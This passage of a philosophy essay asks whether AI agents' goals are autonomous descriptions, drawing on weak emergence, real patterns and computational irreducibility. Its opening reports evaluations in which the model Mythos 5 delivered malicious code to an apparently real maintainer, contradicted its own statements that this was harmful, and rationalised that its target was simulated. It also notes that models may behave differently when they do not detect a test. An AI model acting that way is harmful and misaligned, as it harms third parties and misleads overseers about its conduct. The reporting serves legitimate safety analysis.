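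Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run at AISI without internet access. They started just before the model submitted the code, from a summary of its earlier work, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four insertions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it carried on with the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. Anyone who used its answers to predict what it would do would have wrongly expected it to stop. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three in 25.

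The goal of completing the assigned task fits this behaviour better, and Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was probably biased towards it. Mythos 5 often produced arguments that the maintainer was part of the simulation, for instance because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many real developers have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument of this sort, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model continue.

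The forecast that a model will do whatever completes the task also had mixed success when eight models were run through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. All eight had the same kind of task, so a forecaster would have to find out separately how far each model will go to finish it. Even careful tests may not settle that, because Anthropic's newer models attacked less but also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, and they may behave differently when they do not detect a test.

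### The cost of learning the goals

A forecast that an engine will beat a novice takes a moment, but the ratings behind it summarise many earlier games. If learning a system's goals costs L operations and each forecast then costs c, the average cost over n forecasts is

L/n + c.

Running the system instead takes R units of computation each time, so forecasting from goals takes less computation in total only if n is greater than L/(R − c).

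The donation study allows a rough estimate of L. Slama and colleagues put 2,556 pairs to each model five times, for a total of 12,780 questions. Suppose that each question and reply takes 100 tokens and that the model is the one with 100 billion active weights, which needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. Learning the ranking then takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, as many as the model needs for nearly 1,300 such answers. Anyone who wanted to forecast fewer answers than that would do less computation by running the model, even if the forecasts themselves took none. The ranking also covers only 72 donation recipients and has little bearing on how well the model works.

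Learning to predict a model's behaviour takes more work when the tasks are longer. To measure how often a model broke an airline's rules, Blandfort and Pawar ran eight conversations per task, each with up to 40 steps. They limited another evaluation to 50 scenarios because each one was long. A forecaster can avoid some of this work by using measurements of other models, but only for behaviour that the models share.

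The forecast may also take more computation than it seems to. If a second language model of the same size produces it after 500 tokens of reasoning, c is 10¹⁴ operations, half as many as the 1,000-token answer takes. The saving becomes large only when the task is long. A week of work might take an agent 10 million tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 20,000 times as many as the forecast. But most of the successful forecasts above concern single choices, so there is less evidence that forecasts are right for the long tasks where they would save the most computation.

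Learning to make goal-level predictions takes more resources than making them. A person who predicts that a booking agent will compare prices relies on decades of experience with other people and their goals. A language model that makes the same forecast has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If its training took 10²⁵ operations, that is as much computation as producing 50 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, and no single set of forecasts could save enough computation to offset it.

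It would be unfair to count all of that against goal-level prediction, because the same training also supports forecasts about everyone and everything else, and running a copy of the agent also requires trained weights. If we leave training out on both sides, only L, c and R remain, and P2 holds for long tasks once someone has learned the relevant goals.

Training still matters to how we understand the forecast, though. "It wants the cheapest flight" is a short description only if the reader already knows how people who want cheap flights behave. Most of the information comes from the reader's knowledge of human beings. A person who honestly said that an attack would harm a stranger would usually not carry it out. Mythos 5 did, so in that case knowledge of human beings led to the wrong forecast.

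## Weak emergence and the two grades of autonomy

Even if P1 and P2 are true of a network, P3 still has to link the amount of computation prediction requires to autonomy. The best-known argument of this kind is Bedau's theory of weak emergence, which starts from computational irreducibility and concludes that some large-scale descriptions have ontological autonomy and others only epistemic autonomy.

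### Derivable, but only by simulation

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system of small parts, a rule for how the parts change, and some large-scale state of the whole. The state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the system's "external conditions", but only by simulation, which means applying the rule again and again from those conditions. External conditions are the starting state, whatever enters the system from outside, and the results of any chance events. For the booking agent, they are the prompt, the web pages it reads and the random numbers used to pick its tokens.

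Weak emergence is not mysterious, because the large scale must be derivable from the small scale, which determines everything that happens there. The requirement that the derivation be possible only by simulation excludes trivial cases, such as being a circle. A figure can be a circle although its individual points have no shape, but anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle.

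For Bedau, the word "only" concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people have found. If a future Newton discovered a shortcut for deriving a system's behaviour, this would show that the behaviour had never been weakly emergent. Weak emergence does not depend on computing speed either, because a "Laplacian supercalculator" would finish long before us but would still have to go through the same steps.

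This is a strong claim about derivations, but Laplace's demon can always run the simulation, so it does not need large-scale descriptions. Irreducibility by itself therefore supports only the epistemic conclusion, C1.

Bedau's main example comes from the Game of Life. Each cell of an endless grid has eight neighbours. A living cell stays alive if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A lone cell dies at once, and a square block of four never changes. It is much less obvious whether the R pentomino, five cells roughly in the shape of the letter, will ever stop growing. It grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns for hundreds of steps. Running it shows that after 1,103 steps it settles into patterns that stay still or blink, in an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from small moving patterns that have left the area. Bedau concludes that the end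 of its growth is weakly emergent.

Bedau admits he knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to find this out, and he relies on empirical support for the claim. P1 rests on the same kind of evidence.

### Six gliders by accident and six from a gun

In a later paper, Bedau considers the objection that a weakly emergent pattern is just the sum of many small causal histories. If so, a large-scale explanation only saves us from tracing those histories and doesn't correspond to any further structure in the world. Bedau thinks the objection holds for some weakly emergent patterns but not others, and illustrates the difference with gliders.

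A glider is a pattern of five cells in the Game of Life that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An irregular mess of living cells might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. We could explain that stream only by tracing the histories of the cells involved, so a large-scale description of it would have at most epistemic autonomy.

The same six gliders could also come from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders at regular intervals. The histories of the cells explain this stream too, but they omit that the gun would have fired six more gliders just like these if other patterns had destroyed the first six, and that a different gun of the right kind would have produced the same stream. "It is a glider gun" explains all these cases together, and Bedau concludes that the explanation has ontological autonomy.

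Bedau makes the same argument about traffic. A transit strike puts so many cars on the road that everyone is late for work. Each driver is stuck behind particular cars with particular histories, but the traffic would still have jammed with different cars, because its density was above a critical level.

Another example is 2-2 Life, a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell is alive at the next step if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost any sufficiently dense starting pattern produces a chaotic "slime" that spreads without end. Moving a few cells at the start changes the details of the slime, but it still spreads.

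### Robustness without irreducibility

The argument about the glider gun has three premises:

(W1) The stream of gliders follows from the details only by simulation.

(W2) Indefinitely many other arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream.

(W3) If many arrangements lead to the same large-scale result, there is a large-scale regularity that exists whatever any predictor can do.

So the description of the pattern as a gun has ontological autonomy.

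The conclusion follows from W2 and W3 alone. W1 is also true of the accidental stream, as far as anyone knows, and Bedau grants that stream only epistemic autonomy. So irreducibility is not enough for ontological autonomy.

It is not necessary either, because W1 is doubtful for the gun. The gun in Bedau's example fires every 46 steps. Someone can follow it for 46 steps, check that it has returned to its original pattern apart from one departing glider, and calculate that it will have fired about 21,700 times after a million steps. A longer forecast takes hardly any more work. Irreducibility rules out this kind of shortcut, yet the shortcut does not make the gun any less real as a large-scale structure.

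| Case | Only by simulation? | Same result from many other arrangements? | Bedau's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six gliders by accident | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | Epistemic autonomy |
| Six gliders from a gun | Not beyond the first 46 steps | Yes | Ontological autonomy |
| Slime spreads in 2-2 Life | Not for some starting patterns | Yes, nearly all | Ontological autonomy |
| A rule that makes every cell alive | No | Yes, all | Not emergent |

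The last row shows a rule Bedau calls All Life, under which every cell is alive from the next step onwards, whatever the starting pattern. No regularity could be more robust, and it would count as ontologically autonomous under W2 and W3 alone. W1 excludes such trivial cases from the theory, but it gives no further reason to think the regularity exists.

The entry for 2-2 Life needs a short proof. Suppose that the highest row with any living cells contains exactly two, side by side. In the row above, the cell over each of them touches both, so it comes alive. The other cells in that row touch at most one living cell and stay dead. At the next step, the highest living row is therefore one row further up and again contains exactly two cells side by side, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. This shows, without any simulation, that such a pattern never stops spreading, whatever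 the rest of it looks like. It does not show that the number of living cells keeps rising.

The proof also bears on a dispute between Bedau and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that large-scale regularities in the Game of Life reduce to small-scale ones because they are logical or mathematical constructions out of them. Bedau replies that the arrangements behind a regularity in a cellular automaton are as varied as those behind any law in biology or psychology. The arrangements are that varied, but the proof covers infinitely many of them without listing them. A regularity can be robust and still follow quickly from the small-scale rule, so a proof of the whole law of 2-2 Life would not make the slime any less robust.

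W2 has its own weakness. Bedau says that the stream would have survived any change that left a gun of the same kind in place, which is close to saying that it would have survived any change that didn't stop it. One could equally say that the accidental stream would have survived any change that left the important part of the mess alone. The claim is informative when we can describe the range of changes without mentioning the result. For 2-2 Life the range is "almost any dense enough start", and for traffic it is "any set of cars above the critical density". The gun meets this standard less well, because changing a single cell can transform what happens in the Game of Life, though the gun does have the independent feature that it keeps firing after something destroys its gliders.

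We can describe such a range for the booking agent. Suppose that it books the cheapest flight from a list of ten. It may have compared the prices, or it may have picked the top entry on a site that lists the cheapest flight first. We can shuffle the list, reword the request, or remove the cheapest flight, and see whether the agent still books the cheapest one available. If it does so throughout, "it wants the cheapest flight" resembles "it is a glider gun". If it always picks the top entry, the original booking resembles the accidental stream, at least as evidence of that goal.

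This test does not measure how much computation the network needs. A ten-line program that sorts fares would pass it perfectly, although anyone can predict the program's output without running it. P3 relies on how much computation prediction takes, so it corresponds to W1 and supports at most C1. An argument for C2 needs counterparts of W2 and W3, and the evidence for them has to come from changing the circumstances and observing what the system does.

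The result may hold for one network and not for others. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking no matter how strongly the inserted messages suggested that its target was real, which is a robust regularity. But two of the other models in the simulated scenarios never attempted an attack, so "it does whatever completes the task" is not a regularity across networks given the same kind of task.

### Irreducible below, regular above

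The philosopher of science Philippe Huneman makes regularity part of the definition of emergence. His *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008) first defends W1 by arguing that the need for simulation does not depend on human abilities. Its evidence is a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a set of identical machines. At every step, all the machines receive the same signal, 0 or 1, which depends on how many of them are in each state. If the rule for the signal treats all the states alike, as "send 0 if every state is equally common" does, predicting the machines at a later time T takes only polynomial time. If the rule singles out particular states, prediction is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP.

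The difference between the two kinds of rule is mathematical, so a more intelligent predictor could not remove it. But it depends on the unproved but widely held assumption that PSPACE-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. It also applies to prediction across all rules and starting states of a given kind, so it does not show that one particular machine, or one trained network, has no shortcut.

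Huneman then points out that irreducible processes include ones with purely random results, which hardly anyone would call emergent. He therefore looks for order in the process as well. Physicists have developed filters that remove the regular background from a cellular automaton's pattern. In some automata, this reveals "domains", which are regions with a repeating texture, and "particles", which move between domains and collide in predictable ways. In rule 22, a filter reveals no such structure. Huneman reserves the interesting kind of emergence for processes that are irreducible in detail but also have this higher-level order. Many of Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata may also have both features. The philosopher Nora Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes an amendment with a similar aim, requiring that the emergent state have a description shorter than a full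 listing.

On Huneman's account, emergence belongs to processes and only indirectly to their results. If every cell in a row of alternating black and white cells changes colour at each step, we can work out the whole pattern from whether the number of steps is odd or even, so the pattern isn't emergent. The same blinking pattern can be emergent if it arises from a simulated population whose members imitate their neighbours. By this standard, the network's booking of the cheapest flight might be emergent while the fare-sorting program's identical booking is not. But the forecast "it will book the cheapest" works equally well for both, and it depends on agent-level order rather than on irreducibility in the underlying computation.

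### Where simulation ends

All these definitions depend on a clear distinction between simulating a system and deriving its behaviour in some other way. Berenstain cites the philosopher Alan Baker's suggestion that, for Bedau, simulating means applying the update rule one time step after another. People depart slightly from this even for the R pentomino. They ignore the infinitely many dead cells far from the pattern, and after step 1,103 they stop simulating and start reasoning. For example, a square block never changes, because each of its living cells has three living neighbours and so survives, while each dead cell next to it has at most two and so stays dead. Simulation alone could never show that the pattern will not grow again, because it would have to run for ever.

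A very short derivation avoids simulation by using two premises, that the pattern is an R pentomino and that R pentominoes stop growing. Bedau has to exclude this derivation. He could require anyone who uses the second premise to have good reason to believe it, which leads back to someone's simulation, but then the definition refers to what a particular predictor knows. Or he could require a method that works for many starting patterns. This fits the mathematics better, since irreducibility does not apply to a single finite result that someone can store.

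Whether a network's answer is "derivable only by simulation" can also depend on what we count as its small-scale parts, and Bedau accepts that this choice shifts with our interests. In the Game of Life, the cells and steps are an obvious choice. In a network, we might choose single multiplications, whole layers or complete forward passes. Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and the method extends to larger matrices. A computer that processes a long prompt this way gets the same results apart from rounding, but it never performs many of the multiplications in the standard method. It therefore simulates the network layer by layer but not multiplication by multiplication.

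Weak emergence is still objective, because once we fix the parts and the steps, whether a shortcut exists does not depend on our ability to find one. Mathematicians similarly define an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of whole numbers, and the definition does not depend on anyone's skill with fractions. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility partly settles what counts as a simulation, but we still have to specify the system's states.

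### Underivable and still reducible

The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that Bedau's criterion is epistemic, even if it is objective. According to Berenstain, Wilson's reason is that a large-scale state could be derivable only by simulation and still be nothing over and above the small-scale states. Bedau accepts this premise and presents it as an advantage, because the reducibility of weakly emergent things makes his theory compatible with materialism.

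A theorem about sorting supports Wilson. Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. This limit is objective, since it applies even to Laplace's demon. But nobody infers from it that the sorted list is a new kind of thing, or that its order is autonomous from the items. An objective minimum amount of work therefore does not show that any further structure exists.

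Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, replies that weak emergence involves a distinctive, complex pattern of small-scale causes in nature, which exists whether or not anyone studies it. This answers the view that emergence is only a feeling of surprise. It is a weaker reply to Wilson, because a pattern of small-scale causes is a fact about the small scale. *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* (2008) reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that such models can explain particular cases of emergence but shed no light on general metaphysical questions about it.

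Bedau has a better reply for robust cases. He thinks a world in which biology and economics have their own laws differs from one in which every science reduces to physics, and that it would be strange to call this difference merely epistemological. This reply relies on W2 and W3, not on irreducibility, and it assumes that the sciences are autonomous in the relevant sense, which a reductionist would dispute.

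In *Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson defines a higher-level feature as weakly emergent if it has some, but not all, of the causal powers of the feature on which it depends. Wilson reserves "strong" emergence for a feature with a power that its base lacks. The booking agent's goal might be weakly emergent. Together, the weights and the text so far have the power to make the agent compare fares and the power to make it write "lowest" where it might have written "cheapest". The goal has only the first power. This definition doesn't refer to derivation or to how much computation prediction takes, so a network with a known shortcut could satisfy it just as well. It does require the goal to have a stable set of powers, which is doubtful if a stray remark in the prompt or a hidden instruction on a web page can change what the agent does.

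### Exact and ordinary predictions

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects to W1 on different grounds, arguing that computational irreducibility rules out a shortcut only for predictions that cover every case, extend indefinitely far ahead or are perfectly exact. Scientific predictions are never like this. They vary in how accurate and certain they are and how far ahead they reach, and forecasters score them accordingly.

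One common measure is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it squares the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and 1 if the outcome happened, or 0 if it did not. These squares are added up for each forecast, and the totals are averaged over all the forecasts. A forecaster who is always certain of the right outcome scores 0, and one who is always certain of a wrong outcome scores 2. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, two weather forecasters are both right on six days out of ten. The one who is always 60 per cent confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90 per cent confident scores 0.66.

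We can score forecasts of the booking agent in the same way. With the two equally common wordings from before, it books the cheapest flight 98 and 78 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only its goal forecasts 88 per cent each time and can expect a score of about 0.21. Someone who also knows the wording can expect about 0.19, and a perfect copy with the same inputs and random numbers scores 0. Someone who forecasts 50 per cent every time scores 0.5. Knowing only the goal therefore removes more than half of the error of the 50 per cent forecast, and irreducibility does not prevent a small distilled model from predicting as well or better.

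This leads to a dilemma for Bedau. If "unpredictable except by simulation" means that a process can't be predicted exactly without simulating it, then every natural process qualifies. A simple formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum, but no formula gives the exact position of a real one, so a real pendulum would be as emergent as the ball in a pinball machine. If the phrase means unpredictable by ordinary standards of accuracy, the definition separates some processes from others, but irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability. A "pinball genius" could predict the ball's position very accurately without simulating the game.

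The first half of the dilemma is less damaging for computers than for pendulums. A network's output is a finite string of tokens, and a copy on the same set-up can reproduce it to the last bit, so exact prediction is routine. The exact standard also divides computational systems into two groups, since rule 90 has an exact shortcut and rule 30 has no known one. Bedau can therefore keep that standard for networks, but then only the exact output is a candidate for weak emergence. That the agent will book a cheap flight is a coarse outcome, so the second half of the dilemma applies to it in full.

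Tabatabaei Ghomi considers three ways to read Huneman's proposal and finds a problem with each. If emergence means that the details are unpredictable but the large scale is predictable, irreducibility doesn't guarantee enough, because it rules out only perfectly exact prediction of the details. If emergence means that exact prediction is impossible but rough prediction is possible, almost everything in nature qualifies. On the third reading, emergent things are those that become predictable after coarse-graining. Tabatabaei Ghomi finds this reading the most promising, but it needs a measure of how much coarse-graining is allowed, and irreducibility doesn't supply one.

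### Degrees of emergence

Emergence might come in degrees because prediction does, as Bedau has always allowed. In the central cases, a finite and feasible simulation is the only way to derive the result. In weaker cases, a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice, and in stronger cases even the simulation is infeasible or infinite. Nobody can show that a given language model's answers belong among the central cases, because there might be a shortcut that nobody can find.

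The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to quantify weak emergence. As Tabatabaei Ghomi describes his proposal, the more simulation it takes to derive a fact, the more emergent that fact is. Bedau calls this the most precise definition of its kind but does not commit to any measure. The difficulty, which Hovda acknowledges, is that the amount of simulation depends on the formal system used for the derivation and on what counts as a step.

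A square block in the Game of Life is still there after a million steps. A formal system without mathematical induction has no general way to argue from each step to the next, so the natural derivation of this fact applies the update rule a million times. With induction, one application is enough, because a pattern that does not change in one step will never change. The fact's degree of emergence is therefore about a million times higher without induction than with it.

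For a network, the number of simulation steps depends on what counts as a step. The booking agent's 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ steps if a step is one multiplication or addition, but only 1,000 if it is a forward pass. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that such a number reflects our choice of formalism at least as much as the phenomenon. A defender could instead make only comparisons, and call one fact more emergent than another if it takes more simulation in every reasonable system. The exact wording of an answer would then probably rank above the choice of flight, because a method that derives the wording also gives the flight. But this ranking is a problem for anyone who wants to defend the autonomy of goals, because the facts that a goal-level forecast gets right would be among the least emergent facts about the network.

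## Bounded observers and real patterns

Under premise P3, a description is autonomous when no low-level calculation predicts as much with less computation. Whether a calculation is too demanding depends on the predictor's computing resources, and the same forward pass can be infeasible for one predictor and trivial for another.

### Budgets from a person to Laplace's demon

A bounded observer is a predictor with limited time, memory and access to data. The table compares the computing budgets of several observers with the operations needed for two tasks from the booking example. One 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a week of work takes 2 × 10¹⁸.

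| Observer | Operations available | One answer | A week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person doing one operation a second for 80 years | 2.5 × 10⁹ | No | No |
| One server processor running for a year | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | Yes, in seconds | Yes, in about 21 hours |
| All the matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace's demon | Unlimited | Yes | Yes |

Only the person fails, and by a factor of 80,000 even for the single answer.

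The figure for the universe comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd. By a theorem of Margolus and Levitin, a system with average energy E above its lowest state can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A one-kilogram computer that put all its mass to use as energy could reach about 5 × 10⁵⁰. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied this limit to all the matter within the distance that light can have travelled since the Big Bang. If that matter has density ρ and the universe has age t, its energy is about ρc² × (ct)³, so the total is

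operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ elementary logical operations. One multiplication in a network takes thousands of these operations, but that makes little difference on this scale.

Low-level prediction requires the model's weights as well as enough operations. The 100 billion weights fill about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and many companies keep the weights of their best models secret. A customer without the weights cannot calculate the model's answers from its arithmetic, however fast their computer is. For most people, this is the main obstacle to low-level prediction, and it has nothing to do with irreducibility. Customers do need to describe such a model by its goals, but the company's secrecy would be a strange reason to conclude that the model has goals.

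### Davies's argument from a finite universe

In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, the physicist Paul Davies tries to draw an ontological conclusion from the universe's limited capacity for computation. He starts from Rolf Landauer's principle that calculation is a physical process, so a sensible physics should not rely on calculations that nothing in the universe could carry out. On this view, Laplace's demon is limited to about 10¹²⁰ operations. If predicting a system from its parts would take more than that, Davies argues, the microscopic laws do not fully constrain the system, which leaves room for higher-level laws that do not reduce to them.

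Davies applies this to proteins, which are chains of amino acids of 20 kinds. A chain of n amino acids has 20ⁿ possible sequences, or about 10^(1.3n). If each amino acid can take five orientations, each sequence also has 5ⁿ possible shapes, or about 10^(0.7n). Sequences and shapes together give 10^(2n) possible structures, which exceeds 10¹²⁰ once n is more than 60. Counting only sequences raises the threshold to 92. Real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids, and Davies finds it striking that a limit from cosmology is so close to the size of a small protein.

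But the calculation counts every possible protein, while a prediction usually concerns one chain and can ignore the other sequences. Davies also concedes that real proteins fold much faster than they could by trying every shape, so there are shortcuts. By the formula that Lloyd uses, a protein of 100 amino acids that folds in one second can perform at most about 10²⁸ operations while folding. The figure of 10¹²⁰ therefore measures a blind search through possible proteins, which a folding molecule does not perform.

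Any network that someone can run falls below the limit, because running it is a computation inside the universe. Even if each arithmetical operation takes 10,000 elementary ones, the agent's week of work needs only 2 × 10²² elementary operations, about 10⁹⁸ times fewer than 10¹²⁰.

A closer counterpart to Davies's count would be a list of the network's answers to every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens there are about 5 × 10¹²² prompts of just 24 tokens, so nothing in the universe could produce the list. The weights still determine every answer, and computing any one of them takes a modest amount of arithmetic. A short proof can also cover more cases than anyone could list, as the proof about spreading patterns in 2-2 Life does. So Landauer's principle, which many physicists would dispute, gives no reason to think that a network obeys extra laws.

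### Dennett's Martians

If the limits of the universe do not help, a defender of the ontological conclusion has to explain what an unlimited predictor would miss. Dennett takes up this problem in *True Believers* (1981), in a form suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who understand people as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They predict closing prices on Wall Street from the motions of subatomic particles, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. If people have beliefs only for observers who need the intentional stance to predict them, then people have none for the Martians.

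Dennett finds it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is a "perfectly objective" matter. In his example, a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The Martians would still miss a real pattern if they did not notice that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

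In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human compete to make the same prediction. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian gets the same result by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction. To a Martian without the idea of intentions, the human's success would look like magic.

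These examples show that the human's method needs much less computation, but they do not show that the Martians lack any information. A predictor that can calculate what the broker will do can also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with another finger. By running enough variations, it could compile an enormous list of everything the pattern implies about the market. It would lack only the short statement that sums up the list. Someone who accepts only C1 will call that statement a convenience, while a defender of C2 will say it is a fact about the world that the list has a short summary.

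Dennett notices a flaw in the story of the contest. A Martian who makes a bet with someone already treats that person as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that Martians who theorise and communicate must at least see themselves as having beliefs. This is a good point about Martians, but it does not extend to Laplace's demon, which does not need to communicate with anyone.

### Descriptions shorter than the bitmap

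A decade later Dennett made precise the idea that a list can have a short summary. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program had drawn five black bars in each and then added random noise, ranging from very little to enough to hide the bars completely. Recording a rectangle dot by dot, as a "bitmap", takes 900 bits. Dennett says a pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient than the bitmap, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

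If one per cent of the dots have the wrong colour, we can state the rule for the bars, which takes a few dozen bits, and list the nine exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 90. With a tenth of the dots wrong, such a list is as long as the 900-bit bitmap. A more efficient code is still shorter than the bitmap, and needs roughly 730 bits for the exceptions when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half of them are wrong, no code is shorter than the bitmap on average, and the bars have disappeared.

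An observer's eyesight and interests affect which description to use, but not whether a shorter one exists. Dennett illustrates this choice with two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule, expects many errors and sets the odds to allow for them. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's rule is longer and makes fewer errors, but both can get rich. For the booking agent, Jones's rule might be "it books the cheapest flight", which was right 88 per cent of the time in the earlier example. Brown's rule would also specify which wording of the request lowers that rate to 78 per cent.

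Dennett also allows that two descriptions can do about equally well overall but disagree about particular cases, with no way to improve either by looking at its failures. Both patterns are real, and the choice between them is "up to the observer". If people used two such descriptions to attribute different goals to a network, no further fact about the network would settle which goals it had.

Dennett's largest example is a chess-playing computer built out of moving patterns in the Game of Life. Predicting it cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps, or about 10¹⁸ cell updates. Someone who knows that the pattern plays chess can instead look for the best move. A modern processor could also do the cell-by-cell calculation, since the booking agent needs about as many arithmetical operations in a week. Faster computers have made the chess pattern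 less useful as a shortcut since 1991, but it satisfies Dennett's definition as well as it did then.

### Ladyman and Ross's stricter test

Dennett's definition counts a great many patterns as real, since almost any regularity saves a few bits. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened it in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, where they hold that to exist is to be a real pattern. Their definition, as Berenstain quotes it, has two conditions.

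The pattern must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, meaning that an observer there could use it to predict unobserved cases. For instance, many curves fit a share's past prices, but a projectible one would also fit future prices.

The pattern must also encode some structure more efficiently than the bitmap, and there must be at least one such perspective from which some aspect of the structure "cannot be tracked" without it. This excludes patterns that add nothing to others, such as an object made up of Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower, since all our predictions about that object already follow from what we know about the nose and the tower.

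Under this definition, it does not matter that the Martians can do without human goals, as long as some physically possible observer needs them. The booking agent's goal also seems to meet the definition, because a travel company with only a notepad could not keep track of the agent's bookings without referring to that goal.

But this makes the definition too easy to satisfy. An observer with a notepad is physically possible, and so is one who can record much less. An observer who could remember only one word about each flight might have to rely on the rule "it picks the top one", even if the agent compares prices and the cheapest flight is usually at the top. Ladyman and Ross want to exclude such crude approximations, but for this observer the rule is indispensable. If we instead required that no physically possible observer could do without the pattern, the agent's goal would fail along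 with the crude rule, because a server with the weights and inputs can compute every booking. The definition needs some way to choose which observers count, beyond requiring that they be physically possible.

### Berenstain's argument and Humphreys' random states

Berenstain uses Ladyman and Ross's work to defend weak emergence against Wilson's charge that it is merely epistemic. Berenstain starts from two examples by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* treats weak emergence as a form of "inferential" emergence. In one, an automaton starts in a random state and passes only through random states. In the other, it starts in an orderly state and ends in a random one. If simulation is the only way to derive the final states, Bedau's definition counts both as weakly emergent, although neither contains anything like a glider. Berenstain therefore requires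 a weakly emergent state to be compressible as well as derivable only by simulation.

Berenstain argues that the result is metaphysical by appealing to limits that hold for all possible observers. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the natural numbers with the real numbers. We conclude that no such pairing exists, not that our minds are too weak to find it. Similarly, Berenstain thinks that if no possible observer could derive a large-scale state without simulation, something about the state must explain why.

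The requirement of compressibility does not do what Berenstain wants, however, because it fails to exclude the second of Humphreys' examples. If rule 30 starts from a single black cell and runs for a million steps, the final row is about two million cells wide and looks random, but the rule, the starting state and the number of steps completely describe how to produce it. Any state that a simple rule reaches from an orderly start has a similarly short description, provided that the number of steps is also easy to state. Such a row is therefore not random in the mathematical sense that Berenstain adopts. The requirement excludes only the automaton that starts in a random state.

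Compressibility is also difficult to measure. The standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Berenstain relies on the theorem that this length does not depend on the choice of computer, but the theorem allows lengths to differ by up to some constant, which can be large. The constant hardly matters for endless data, but it can determine whether a single finite pattern counts as compressible. The description "It wants the cheapest flight" takes only about 200 bits, but it takes billions if we include a language model to supply the knowledge of people that the forecast relies on.

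*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) suggests measuring the translation between the levels instead. It calls emergence "direct" if the map from small-scale states to large-scale ones is compressible and "incompressible" if it is not, and points out that compressibility is an objective feature of the map. The map that marks all-black blocks under rule 146 can be written in one line. Nobody has written a comparably short rule for identifying a network's goal from its text, so researchers use people or other language models to label goals.

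### Short descriptions that take long to unpack

Rule 30's row shows that the length of a description is easily confused with the time it takes to compute anything from it. Rule 30 has an extremely short description, but no known description that is fast to compute from. Dennett's criterion concerns length, while P1 and P3 concern computing time. Dennett discusses computing time as something to trade against accuracy when choosing a description, but it plays no part in his test of whether a pattern is real.

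Cryptography depends on patterns that exist but that observers with limited computing power can't find. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer sequence of n bits. No polynomial-time test can tell this sequence from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage, but an observer with enough time can do so by trying every seed. If that is the best method and each try takes one operation, a person could find the pattern in 12 days for a 20-bit seed, and a server processor could find it in half a day for a 60-bit seed. A 400-bit seed has more possible values than the number of operations the universe has performed, so only Laplace's demon could find the pattern. Yet the sequence has a short description in all three cases, so by Dennett's definition the pattern is equally real in each.

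Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the observer's time into account. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to correct its predictions.

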